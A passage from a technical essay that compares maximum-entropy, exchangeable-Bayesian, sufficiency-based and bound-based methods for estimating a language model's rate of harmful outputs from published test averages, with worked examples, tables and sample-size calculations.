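Under a flat mixing distribution, the next output has result k with probability (n_k + 1)/(N + K), which is Laplace's rule of succession when there are two possible results. Two of the five grades count as failures, so the probability of a failure is 3/105 if the test contained one failure and 2/105 if it contained none. Weighting these by 0.4 and 0.6 gives 2.4/105, or about 2.3%. Maximum entropy with a uniform reference gave 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is 400 times lower.

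Nobody should adopt 2.3% as the answer either, because 2 of the 2.4 in the numerator comes from the mixing distribution and only 0.4 from the test. Like the counting argument, a flat mixing distribution implies an expected failure rate of 40% before the test, but it gives much more probability to results far from that expectation. An average of exactly 0.01 had a probability of about 10⁻⁶ under this model, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁶⁴ when all sequences were equally likely.

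Other mixing distributions from the Dirichlet family are just as easy to try. Their densities are proportional to q₁^(a₁ − 1) × … × q_K^(a_K − 1), and the prediction becomes (n_k + a_k)/(N + a₁ + … + a_K), as though the reader had already seen a_k outputs with result k. Setting every a_k to 1 gives the flat case. The table adds one distribution with every a_k set to 1/5, so that the reader's initial expectations count as one imaginary output in total. It also adds one that counts as 100 imaginary outputs, with the grade frequencies of the hypothetical earlier model from the previous section, which failed 2% of the time.

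| Mixing distribution | Chance that the test contained a failure | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (every a_k is 1) | 40% | 2.3% |
| Every a_k is 1/5 | 52% | 0.92% |
| 100 imaginary outputs from the earlier model | 86% | 1.4% |

With the earlier model's frequencies as its reference distribution, maximum entropy gave 0.8%, not far from the 1.4% in the last row. The two methods can give similar estimates when both start from relevant data about the tail. When the reader has no such data, exchangeability does not bring the estimates closer.

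### The prior behind maximum entropy

Which mixing distribution would produce the maximum-entropy answer? Porta Mana uses one called the multinomial prior ("prior" being another name for a mixing distribution chosen before the data):

p(q) ∝ L! / ((Lq₁)! × … × (Lq_K)!) × r₁^(Lq₁) × … × r_K^(Lq_K).

When every Lq_k is a whole number, the right-hand side is the probability that L outputs drawn from the reference distribution r have frequencies q. The gamma function extends the factorials to other values. The larger L is, the more firmly the reader expects the long-run frequencies to be close to r.

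Let f be the frequencies in the test. When N and L are both large, the exact formula gives each pair of f and q a weight of roughly

exp[N × H(f; q) + L × H(q; r)],

where H is relative entropy, as before. The first term penalises long-run frequencies that differ from those in the test. The second penalises long-run frequencies that differ from the reference distribution. The result depends on which penalty is stronger.

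If L is much larger than N, the second penalty keeps q at r whatever the average was, so the prediction is r_k. In the running example with a uniform reference, the predicted failure rate would be 40%.

If N is much larger than L, the first penalty forces q to equal f. The remaining weight is exp[L × H(f; r)]. With L itself large, this picks out the frequencies with the greatest relative entropy among those that have the published average, and that is the maximum-entropy distribution. The order of the two steps is essential: the data must first restrict q to distributions with the right average, and the prior then chooses among them. (The label on Porta Mana's equation for this result lists L/N as large, but the text around it and the reasoning both require N/L to be large.)

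The number of outputs must also be much larger than the number of possible results. The finer grading scale from earlier breaks this condition, since it had 101 grades and the test had only 100 outputs. The derivation therefore does not support the failure rate of 3 × 10⁻²³ estimated with that scale.

Porta Mana leaves the general size of the error as an open problem, but we can estimate it for the running example to see how large L must be. A prior worth L imaginary outputs cannot determine a rate much smaller than 1/L. Suppose that L is 1,000, the reference is uniform, and the test is long enough to establish an average of 0.01 beyond doubt. The predicted failure rate is then about 5 × 10⁻⁴, more than eight times the maximum-entropy figure. If L is 100,000, the prediction falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁵, close to the maximum-entropy figure. But N has to be much larger than L, so the test would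 need millions of outputs.

With only 100 outputs, no value of L makes the approximation work. At L = 1 the multinomial prior is nearly flat and the prediction is about 2.3%. The prediction is about 3% at L = 10 and climbs towards 40% as L passes N. Common grades meet the conditions for the approximation much sooner than the rare grades that a reader interested in failures needs.

### Two rolls and twelve

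Porta Mana compares the two methods on a die with a uniform reference distribution. Suppose two rolls averaged 5. They must have been a four and a six or two fives, so neither was a one. For each roll, the exchangeable model gives a probability of zero that it was a one, whereas maximum entropy gives about 2%.

The difference matters more for the third roll. Maximum entropy gives a six a probability of 48%, which is very high after only two rolls of an ordinary die. A flat mixing distribution gives it 3/16, or 19%. With L at 50, the multinomial prior keeps the probabilities nearly uniform, and Porta Mana would still bet on one sixth. After twelve rolls with the same high average, a biased die or throw is a serious possibility, so the exchangeable model favours high numbers, though less than maximum entropy does.

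The comparison also undermines the claim that maximum entropy is the least committal choice. As Porta Mana notes, the exchangeable prediction can have more entropy than the maximum-entropy distribution, because it need not have the observed average. In the running example, the prediction for the next grade under the flat mixing distribution has an entropy of 0.45 bits, compared with 0.245 bits for the maximum-entropy distribution. Maximum entropy is the least committal choice only for someone already certain that the true average is 0.01, and 100 outputs are too few to justify that certainty.

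### Other priors lead to other entropies

Porta Mana traces the exchangeable derivation to Jaynes's analysis of priors over long-run frequencies in *Monkeys, Kangaroos, and N*, first published in 1986, and to later work by Rodríguez and Skilling on "entropic" priors. These priors are proportional to exp[L × H(q; r)] and have the same limits as the multinomial prior.

Justifying such a prior by arguments about information, like those for maximum entropy itself, would leave L and r undetermined and raise the question of what justifies the prior over priors. Porta Mana observes that Jaynes was aware of this regress.

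A different prior has a clearer justification. In the 1920s the logician W. E. Johnson considered readers who believe that the frequencies of other results are irrelevant to predicting a given result. Their mixing distribution must belong to the Dirichlet family. If such a prior is proportional to (q₁ × … × q_K)^L, with L large and N much larger still, the prediction maximises Burg's entropy, Σ ln q_k, instead of Shannon's. For an average grade of 0.01, this gives a failure rate of about 0.58%, roughly 100 times the usual figure.

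Johnson's condition isn't compelling for harm grades, because several outputs at 0.75 would make most people more worried about a grade of 1, and the condition rules that out. But the multinomial prior is no better justified. A reader can accept exchangeability, run an enormous test and follow the laws of probability exactly, and still arrive at either figure. The prior determines which entropy the reader maximises, so exchangeability alone cannot justify maximum entropy.

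### Why more data do not close the gap

Long tests usually overwhelm a prior, but a test that reports only an average will not bring every reader to the maximum-entropy answer, however long it is. Suppose the mixing distribution is flat, as before, and an endless test has shown the average to be exactly 0.01. The reader can rule out every q with a different average but learns nothing about which of the remaining q is correct, so they all remain equally probable.

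This remaining set has four corners, each a distribution in which only one grade above zero ever occurs: 0.25 with probability 4%, 0.5 with probability 2%, 0.75 with probability 1.33%, or 1 with probability 1%. The mean over the set equals the mean of its four corners, so the predicted failure rate is (1.33% + 1%)/4, or 0.58%. Unlimited testing lowers the estimate from 2.3% to 0.58%, but no further.

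Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes*, prove a general result of this kind. They call a constraint reachable if the mixing distribution gives weight to frequencies that satisfy it or come arbitrarily close to doing so. For a reachable constraint, the adjustment that maximum entropy would make disappears as N grows, and conditioning on the data only narrows the mixing distribution to the frequencies that already fit. Their example has three possible results, 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2.2 and a flat mixing distribution. In the limit the probability of a 3 is 0.400, whereas maximum entropy gives 0.438. Exact calculation gives 0.398 for a sample of 100 and 0.400 for one of 1,600, so the probability does not approach the maximum-entropy value as the sample grows. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Putting in the Numbers* found the same disagreement with maximum entropy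 after updating a prior over a die's weights.

The adjustment still applies when no distribution the reader considered possible satisfies the constraint, as when the reader was certain that a die was fair and then learns that its rolls averaged 4.5. Polson and Zantedeschi show that this case reproduces Jaynes's probabilities for the die. The result rests on the conditional limit theorem, which *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* describes as a close relative of de Finetti's theorem. If a large sample of independent results from a known distribution r happens to have an unusual average, a few results picked from that sample behave almost like independent draws from the maximum-entropy distribution with that average and reference r.

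This holds for results inside the sample. Polson and Zantedeschi give the example of a coin with a known 20% chance of heads. If a long run of tosses came up heads 80% of the time, the probability that any given toss in it was heads is close to 80%, but the next toss still has a 20% chance. Their own model avoids this drop from 80% to 20% by imposing the constraint on the entire series, including future tosses. That suits something like a conservation law, which applies to future results as well as past ones. A published test average covers only the outputs in the test, so a reader who was certain of r would have no reason to change the prediction for an output outside it.

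The conditional limit theorem relies on the reader being certain of the long-run frequencies, so the reader can't learn anything about later outputs. A reader who is uncertain about those frequencies can learn, but the answer then depends on the mixing distribution.

### Treating an observed average as an expected value

The usual maximum entropy method sets the expected grade equal to the observed average, which an exchangeable model doesn't need to do. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink calls this step a constraint rule and separates it from the maximisation that follows. Uffink notes that there are several ways to turn data into constraints, and that they lead to very different probabilities. So two readers who use the same data, entropy function and reference distribution can still arrive at different probabilities.

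A commenter on *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* accepts entropy as a measure of how little one assumes, but asks why the average of past observations should equal the expected value of a future one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the two are close but not equal.

In the running example, the flat mixing distribution gives the next output an expected grade of 3.5/105, or 0.033, more than three times the observed average of 0.01. This is why the predicted failure rate can be 2.3%, even though no distribution with an average of 0.01 has a failure rate above 1.33%. Part of the gap arises because the flat distribution gives too much probability to language models that perform badly. But some gap is reasonable, because 100 outputs with an average of 0.01 might well come from a model whose long-run average is 0.02, and that model's failure rate could exceed 1.33%.

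According to *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, a 2005 NASA paper that shares only its title with the 2025 work mentioned earlier, Jaynes discussed three ways to handle uncertainty in measured averages. One can ignore it, extend the method to uncertain constraints, or add constraints on the variance. The paper rejects the first and third and argues that the laws of probability require the second, which Jaynes had dismissed as ad hoc.

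The usual rule was designed for physics. A measurement of energy per particle in a litre of gas averages over more than 10²² particles, so the difference between the average and the expected value is negligible. The derivation from the multinomial prior supports using the rule in such cases, because N exceeds any reasonable L by many orders of magnitude. Safety tests, however, have only hundreds or thousands of outputs, and much of their information about the tail comes from a handful of results or none.

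### When a test finds no failures

The maximum entropy rule does worst when a developer reports no failures among N outputs. Its estimate of the failure rate always equals the published share of failures, so here it is exactly zero, whether N is ten or ten million.

An exchangeable model gives a positive failure rate here, as long as its mixing distribution gives some weight to rates between zero and one. With q as the failure rate, the prediction is

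∫ q (1 − q)^N p(q) dq / ∫ (1 − q)^N p(q) dq.

The factor (1 − q)^N is the probability of N outputs without a failure. As N grows, it shrinks quickly for high values of q but never rules out low ones. With a flat mixing distribution for q, the probability that the next output fails is 1/(N + 2), which is about 1% after 100 outputs without a failure and 0.01% after 10,000.

These numbers also depend on the choice of prior. If the developer instead reports that all 100 outputs received a grade of 0, a flat mixing distribution over the five grades gives a failure rate of 2/105, or 1.9%, although the test again found no failures. The estimate roughly doubles because two of the five grades count as failures, so a distribution that is flat over the grades puts less weight on failure rates near zero than one that is flat over the failure rate.

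There is one way to get the estimate of zero from an exchangeable model, which is to shrink the parameters of a Dirichlet prior towards zero. With both parameters equal to a, the prior predicts a failure rate of a/(N + 2a) after N clean outputs, which approaches zero as a does. But a prior with a very small a puts nearly all its weight on models that almost never fail or almost always do. A reader with this prior would consider a single clean output nearly enough to show that the model is safe.

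The difference matters in practice when a model answers many queries. After 10,000 outputs with no failures, a reader who follows the usual maximum-entropy recipe expects none in the next million queries, while a reader with a flat mixing distribution expects about 100.

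## When an average is a sufficient statistic

A second route to maximum entropy does without the multinomial prior. It assumes that the average of the earlier grades is all that matters for predicting the next output. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic, a concept that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1922. Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Bayesian Theory*, define a version for prediction: given the statistic, the individual results contribute nothing further to the probabilities of future ones. (Strictly, the statistic here is the average together with the number of outputs.)

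This is a strong assumption. In the running example, it means the reader would make the same prediction whether the 100 outputs included one graded 1 or four graded 0.25.

### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Georges Darmois published a theorem about such statistics in 1935, and Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman published versions in 1936. Porta Mana states it in a form that resembles de Finetti's theorem. If the average of O is sufficient at every sample size, then

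P(sequence) = ∫ p(k₁ | λ) × … × p(k_N | λ) × p(λ) dλ, with p(k | λ) = r_k exp(λO_k) / Z(λ).

Here k₁ to k_N are the N results. The reader must reason as though the outputs were independent draws from one member of an exponential family, with λ unknown. The theorem determines neither the reference distribution r nor the prior p(λ). De Finetti's theorem alone allows any set of long-run frequencies, so with five grades there would be four unknown numbers instead of just λ.

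A short calculation shows why this holds for equally spaced grades. Let r and q be two sets of long-run frequencies that the reader considers possible, and let g(O) = q(O)/r(O) be their ratio at grade O. Two outputs at 0.25 have the same total as one at 0 and one at 0.5. If only the total matters, both pairs must be equally strong evidence for q over r, so g(0.25)² = g(0) × g(0.5). Comparing other pairs in the same way gives g(0.5)² = g(0.25) × g(0.75) and g(0.75)² = g(0.5) × g(1). The ratio therefore changes by the same factor from each grade to the next. If we call that factor exp(λ/4), q is proportional to r exp(λO).

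According to *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022), the general theorem is that, under regularity conditions, a family can have a fixed number of sufficient statistics if and only if it is exponential. The best-known condition is that the range of possible results must not depend on the unknown parameter. For example, if results are uniform between 0 and an unknown limit, the largest one seen so far is sufficient, even though the uniform distributions do not form a regular exponential family. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys left this condition out, which invalidates part of his statement of the theorem.

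The condition also matters for harm grades. Suppose a reader is unsure whether a language model can produce only mildly harmful outputs or can also produce outputs graded 1. Four outputs graded 0.25 are compatible with either possibility. One output graded 1 and three graded 0 have the same average but rule out the first possibility, so the average is not sufficient for this reader.

Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini (2000), in *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models*, give conditions, stated entirely in terms of predictions, under which the possible long-run distributions of exchangeable measurements on a continuous scale all cover the same range and belong to one exponential family. The average must be sufficient for prediction at every sample size. As data accumulate, the predictive probability must neither concentrate on sets of negligible size nor vanish on any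 set of appreciable size.

For discrete results, inferring an exponential family from a sufficient total also requires that different sets of results can have the same total. If the only possible values were 0, 1 and √2, the total would determine how many outputs had each value. It would then be sufficient under any exchangeable model, so its sufficiency would not imply an exponential family.

### From many outputs to maximum entropy

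A reader who accepts the sufficiency model predicts the next output by averaging p(k | λ) over λ, weighting each λ by its prior times the probability of the published average under that λ. As N grows, the weight concentrates on the one value of λ whose expected grade equals the published average. This value gives the maximum-entropy distribution. Almost any prior leads to the same result, as long as it does not exclude that value.

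In the running example with a uniform reference, each grade is x times as probable as the one below it, where x = exp(λ/4). Suppose the reader initially considers all values of x between 0 and 1 equally probable. After 100 outputs with an average of 0.01, the weight on x is very nearly proportional to x⁴(1 − x)¹⁰⁰. The predicted failure rate is then 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, three times the maximum-entropy figure of 5.7 × 10⁻⁵. With the same average, it falls to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 outputs and 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ after 10,000. The general exchangeable model came this close only with millions of outputs and an extreme prior.

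Sometimes the reader knows only a range for the average, perhaps because the developer rounded it. Porta Mana shows that for large N the prediction is a mixture of the maximum-entropy distributions for all the averages in the range, weighted by the prior for λ. For a range of 0.005 to 0.02 and the flat prior for x, the mixture gives a failure rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a third of the 4 × 10⁻⁴ that the maximum-entropy rule gives for the same range.

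*The Census and the Second Law* (2017) uses the theorem to defend maximum entropy. It argues that if we assign probabilities using only averages, it is natural to require that the averages be sufficient, and the theorem then leads to maximum-entropy distributions. But the reader of a system card uses only an average because the developer published nothing else, which is no reason to think the unpublished grades are irrelevant. *Bayesian Goodness of Fit Tests* (2018) puts the connection more carefully, describing exponential families as making minimal assumptions beyond the sufficiency of the statistic, but for harm grades, sufficiency is the assumption that most needs support.

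### Pass-or-fail results

When each result is a pass or a failure, sufficiency follows from exchangeability. Any two sequences with the same length and the same number of failures are reorderings of each other, so they have the same probability, and it cannot matter which outputs failed. If a developer publishes the number of failures and the number of outputs, a reader who accepts exchangeability would learn nothing more about the failure rate from the individual results. The share of failures alone is not enough. With a flat mixing distribution, one failure in 100 outputs gives a predicted rate of about 2%, and 100 in 10,000 gives about 1%.

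Lauritzen (1984), in *Extreme Point Models in Statistics*, treats this as one case of a general theory. The modeller chooses a statistic and, for each of its values, the relative probabilities of the data sets that have that value. These choices determine a collection of basic distributions, called "extreme points", and every distribution consistent with the choices is a unique mixture of them. If the statistic is the number of failures and all orders are equally probable, the extreme points are the distributions of independent trials with a fixed failure rate, and the result is de Finetti's theorem.

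Other statistics suit results that are only partially exchangeable. In a long conversation, one failure may make the next more likely, so three passes followed by three failures should have a different probability from three passes alternating with three failures. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, assume only that two sequences are equally probable if they start in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of transition, such as pass to failure. For processes that keep returning to their starting state, this is true exactly when the process is a mixture of Markov chains, in which the probability of each result depends only on the result before it. A reader would then need the first result and the number of each kind of transition. If results are exchangeable only within each prompt, the reader would need a failure count for each prompt.

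A single count can be sufficient even without exchangeability. Lauritzen considers independent trials in which the odds of failure on trial n are π_n × exp(θ), where every π_n is known but θ is not. Prompts of known relative difficulty would fit this model. The total number of failures is sufficient for θ at every sample size, but we can learn θ exactly from an endless test only if the sum of π_n / (1 + π_n)² is infinite. If later prompts become safer too quickly, some uncertainty about θ remains no matter how many we test.

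### Graded results

For graded results, exchangeability makes the counts of the five grades sufficient. The average is sufficient only if every distribution the reader considers possible is the reference distribution tilted by exp(λ × grade) for some λ, so the true distribution must also have that form.

Choosing the average as the sufficient statistic does not determine the reference distribution. Bernardo and Smith make the same point with the gamma distributions, where the sum is sufficient for every fixed value of the shape parameter, but each value gives a different exponential family. In Lauritzen's terms, choosing a reference means choosing the relative probabilities of data sets with the same total. A uniform reference makes all sequences with the same total equally probable. Lauritzen notes that such a choice can be justified by symmetry or by maximum entropy. Appealing to maximum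 entropy would be circular in a defence of maximum entropy, and there is no obvious symmetry between one severely harmful output and four mildly harmful ones.

Suppose a grader mostly gives 0 or 1, and the true probabilities of the five grades are 0.9885, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0085. The average is 0.01 and the failure rate is 0.95%. Under a uniform reference, each grade's probability should be the same multiple of the probability of the grade below it, but here the multiples are about 0.001, 1, 1 and 8.5. As the test got longer, the sufficiency model would converge on a failure rate of 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the reader would grow more confident in that figure even though it is too low by a factor of about 170.

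A reader with the raw grades could quickly check the assumption without knowing λ, because in a family of this kind with a uniform reference, all sequences with a given total are equally probable whatever the parameter is. Diaconis (2022) uses this fact in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*. Of the 4,421,275 possible sequences in the running example, only 100 contain a grade of 1. Given the average, 99 zeros and a single 1 would therefore have a probability of about 1 in 44,000 under the model, while four outputs at 0.25 would be unsurprising.

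Diaconis, a subjectivist about probability, objects to significance tests based on such calculations because they violate the likelihood principle, which bases inference only on the probability of the data actually observed. A Bayesian reader can instead compare the sufficiency model with the exchangeable model under a flat mixing distribution. The exchangeable model makes all five possible sets of grades equally probable, so a grade of 1 favours it by about 8,800 to 1, while four grades of 0.25 favour the sufficiency model by about 4.4 to 1.

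These checks work only if the reader chooses the reference distribution before seeing the grades. Otherwise, any single distribution of grades fits the assumption, because it is a tilted version of itself with λ equal to zero. In that case, the reader needs grades from at least two versions of the language model. If the assumption holds, the ratio of each grade's new frequency to its old one should change by a constant factor from one grade to the next. Training that made severe outputs rarer and mild ones more common would break this pattern, since the ratio would rise from grade 0 to grade 0.25 and fall further up the scale.

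### A second published average

Porta Mana's main objection concerns new information about the same test. Suppose the developer in the running example also publishes the variance of the grades, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Each of the five possible sets of grades has a different variance, so the reader can tell which one occurred. A variance of 0.0099 means that one output had grade 1 and the other 99 had grade 0.

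Adding the variance leaves the sufficiency model's predicted failure rate at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, because only the average is relevant to future outputs in that model. The variance can change only the retrodiction, and it raises the chance that any given tested output was a failure from 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1%. In the exchangeable model with a flat mixing distribution, the predicted rate rises from 2.3% to 2.9%. The maximum entropy prediction rises from 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1% when the variance is added as a constraint, because only grades of 0 and 1 are compatible with this average and variance.

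The usual maximum-entropy method is meant to accept new constraints in this way. Porta Mana concludes that the method is better seen as an approximation to an exchangeable model than to a sufficiency model. A reader could switch to a model in which the average and the variance are jointly sufficient, but Porta Mana regards that as cheating, because the variance was irrelevant under the first model.

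A defender can reply that sufficiency is a hypothesis, and that scientists ordinarily revise hypotheses that fail a test. Lauritzen suggests that statisticians build models by choosing interesting summaries of the data, which fits this view. A reader can also plan for such a revision by giving some probability to a broader model from the start, then using the evidence to decide between the two models.

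That is a good way to proceed, but it means giving up the claim that only the average matters. Suppose that, after seeing the average, the reader assigns 99% probability to the sufficiency model and 1% to the exchangeable model with a flat mixing distribution. The predicted failure rate is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and more than half of it comes from the exchangeable model. If the reader then learns from the variance that a single output received grade 1, the probability of the exchangeable model rises to about 99% and the predicted failure rate rises to 2.8%.

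A reader who has only the average cannot check the assumption this way, because every average between 0 and 1 matches some value of λ. The evidence for it has to come from detailed grades, from the same test or comparable ones, and those grades are also direct evidence about the tail.

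## The view that averages support only bounds

A reader who cannot check an assumption about the tail can decline to make one. In the running example, the average shows that the test contained at most one failure. To estimate a single failure rate, the reader also needs a reference distribution, a prior or an assumption of sufficiency, none of which the developer published. The same average has so far led to estimates of 0.006%, 0.02%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 2.3%. These estimates differ by up to a factor of 400 because of assumptions that the reader cannot test, so the reader can honestly report only the range of failure rates that the published figures allow.

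### Sharp bounds by linear programming

Suppose first that 0.01 is the exact long-run average. Then, by the earlier minimax argument, the failure rate is at most 0.01/0.75, or 1.33%. This is a case of Markov's inequality: the probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least c is at most its average divided by c. The lower bound is zero, because every output graded above 0 could have a grade of 0.25. Both bounds are sharp, meaning that each is the failure rate of some distribution with an average of 0.01.

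Linear programming extends this to any set of published averages. The unknowns are the probabilities of the five grades, which must be non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce each published average. These conditions are all linear, so a computer can find the largest and smallest failure rates consistent with them. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) derives Markov's inequality in this way, along with the two-point distribution that attains it.

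We can check such a bound by hand. For the upper bound, we need a formula in the grade g that is at least 0 at every grade and at least 1 at every failing grade. The average of such a formula can never be less than the failure rate. If we know only the average grade, the best formula is g/0.75, which gives Markov's bound. Suppose the developer also reports that the squared grades average 0.006. Then we can use (8g² − 2g)/3, which equals 0, 0, 1/3, 1 and 2 at the five grades and averages (0.048 − 0.02)/3, or 0.93%. For the lower bound, we need a formula that is at most 0 at the passing grades and at most 1 at the failing ones. We can use 2g² − g, which averages 0.012 − 0.01, or 0.2%. The second published average therefore narrows the range from 0–1.33% to 0.2–0.93%, without any assumption about the shape of the distribution.

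Further averages do not always help this much. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, study quantities with a known mean and standard deviation but no upper or lower limit. The probability of a value at least two standard deviations above the mean can be as high as 1/5. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If it is at most 3, the bound falls only to 2/11. If the distribution also has no skew, an older formula lowers the bound to 2/19, or 10.5%. Given the mean and standard deviation, maximum entropy selects the normal distribution, for which the probability is 2.3%. So even knowing that the first four moments matched a normal distribution would not rule out a probability more than four times as high.

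### Allowing for sampling error

The developer's 0.01 is the average of only 100 grades, and the long-run average could be higher. The usual way to allow for this is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate U at which a test would have only a 5% chance of finding as few failures as it did. For k failures in N independent outputs, U solves

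Σ (N choose j) × Uʲ × (1 − U)^(N − j) = 0.05,

where the sum runs over j from 0 to k. With no failures this becomes (1 − U)^N = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N). Because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3, U is close to 3/N, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Kaur applies the exact formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model produced no harmful output on any of them, the upper limit would be 0.57%, or one in 174.

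For one failure in 100 outputs, the equation is (1 − U)¹⁰⁰ + 100U(1 − U)⁹⁹ = 0.05, and U is about 4.7%. For no failures in 100, U is 3.0%. The reader of the running example does not know whether there was one failure or none, and must therefore use 4.7%. The average alone cannot give a tighter limit, because if a model's outputs all score either 0 or 0.75, the total is 1 or less exactly when the test contains at most one failure. The 4.7% limit is 3.5 times Markov's bound, which was calculated as if the average were exact, and about 800 times the maximum-entropy answer.

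The 95% means that over many such tests, at least 95% of the limits would lie above the true failure rate. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the zero-failure formula to bound false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, and cautions that the result is neither a probability distribution for the error rate nor a prediction that no errors will occur. The formula requires that the tester fix the number of trials in advance and that the trials be independent, so the limit is less reliable when outputs are correlated.

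The lower end of the interval provides little information about rare failures. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), the lower limit for harmful outputs is often zero in practice, because a higher one would take an enormous number of samples. A lower limit of zero does not justify ignoring the risk, as James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand pointed out about medical studies in 1983. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) treats their article as the seminal discussion of the problem.

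### How much a clean test can show

An upper limit exists for a test of any size, but it may be too high to distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. Kaur measures how well a clean test makes that distinction. Let one hypothesis be that the failure rate is p, which is unacceptable, and the other that it is r × p, which is acceptable, with r between 0 and 1. After n independent outputs without a failure, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

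[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The smallest value that this factor can reach within a given testing budget sets what Kaur calls the evidential ceiling of a clean test. To bring the factor down to τ, the test needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

Kaur sets r to 0.5, so that the acceptable model fails half as often as the unacceptable one, and obtains these sample sizes:

| What the clean test must achieve | p = 10⁻² | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 10⁻⁵ |
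|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that could benefit if developers came to distrust their existing tests. But the numbers are easy to recompute, and all sixteen are correct. For example, when p is 10⁻², ln 0.1 / ln(0.99/0.995) = −2.3026 / −0.005038 ≈ 457.1, which rounds up to 458. The choice of r matters less than one might expect. If the acceptable model never failed, the samples in the first three rows could be about half as large, but no smaller. If it failed 90% as often as the unacceptable one, they would have to be five times as large.

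The required factor depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the clean test must divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 100. AdvBench has too few prompts for that even at a failure rate of 10⁻², though it has enough to divide the odds by 10.

When a failure rate p of 1% is compared with half that rate, a clean run of 520 prompts and a run with one failure both favour the safer model. A model with a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce between two and three. Kaur finds that the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the run with one failure, and presents this as a case where a clean sheet outweighs a failure. Kaur acknowledges that the single failure favours the safer model here, but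 comparing only the amounts of evidence hides this. A single failure counts against the model only when p is below about 0.27%.

Kaur also assumes that a developer could run at most 100,000 independent trials, in which case no clean test could halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Angell and colleagues drew more than three million outputs from each of several small models, but these came from only 313 prompts and so are far from three million independent trials. A well-chosen attack can also lower the odds more than a large number of ordinary prompts. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack divides the odds by nine. At a rate of 10⁻³, the same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. To know those percentages, however, the tester must try the attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

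Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than bounding one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. This is another reason to be cautious about system cards that report only changes from the previous model.

### The worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

Bayesian inference gives the probability that the next output will fail, which a confidence limit does not. But it requires a prior, and most people cannot justify a complete one. Researchers in software reliability, many of them at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is below some level. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives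 the worst prediction.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work out the simplest case. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y. Before any testing, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on a rate of exactly y and probability x on certain failure. The predicted failure rate is then

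x + y − xy.

With 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.05%, the worst-case prediction is 1.05%, nearly all of it from the 1% of doubt. The authors consider such results too conservative to be useful. Testing lowers the prediction quickly, because even one success rules out certain failure. The worst prior must then place the doubt on a rate high enough to raise the prediction but low enough to be compatible with the test results. After 50 successes and no failures, the worst-case prediction is 0.057%.

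It can never fall below 0.05%, however long the test, unless the assessor says more about rates below that level. The assessor could, for example, give some probability to the software having no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show that if this probability is 50%, a year without failures guarantees a more than 80% chance of another such year at the same level of use. If it is 90%, the guarantee rises above 95%. This approach suits a language model less well than a simple program that someone might prove correct, because a model that samples its outputs gives some probability to a vast number of texts, some of which will be failures.

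Strigini and Povyakalo also warn that a prior that looks pessimistic can lead to an optimistic conclusion, as did the earlier prior split between models that almost never fail and models that almost always do. The worst prior therefore depends on the test result and the prediction, so a prior chosen for one question can't be reused for others.

The table applies the method to a test of 100 independent outputs. In the first row, the reader is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. In the second, the reader splits that 90% into 40% for rates up to 0.01% and 50% for rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

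| Stated beliefs | Worst case before the test | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of at most 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.14% | 100% |
| The same, with the 90% divided | 10.1% | 0.10% | 2.4% |

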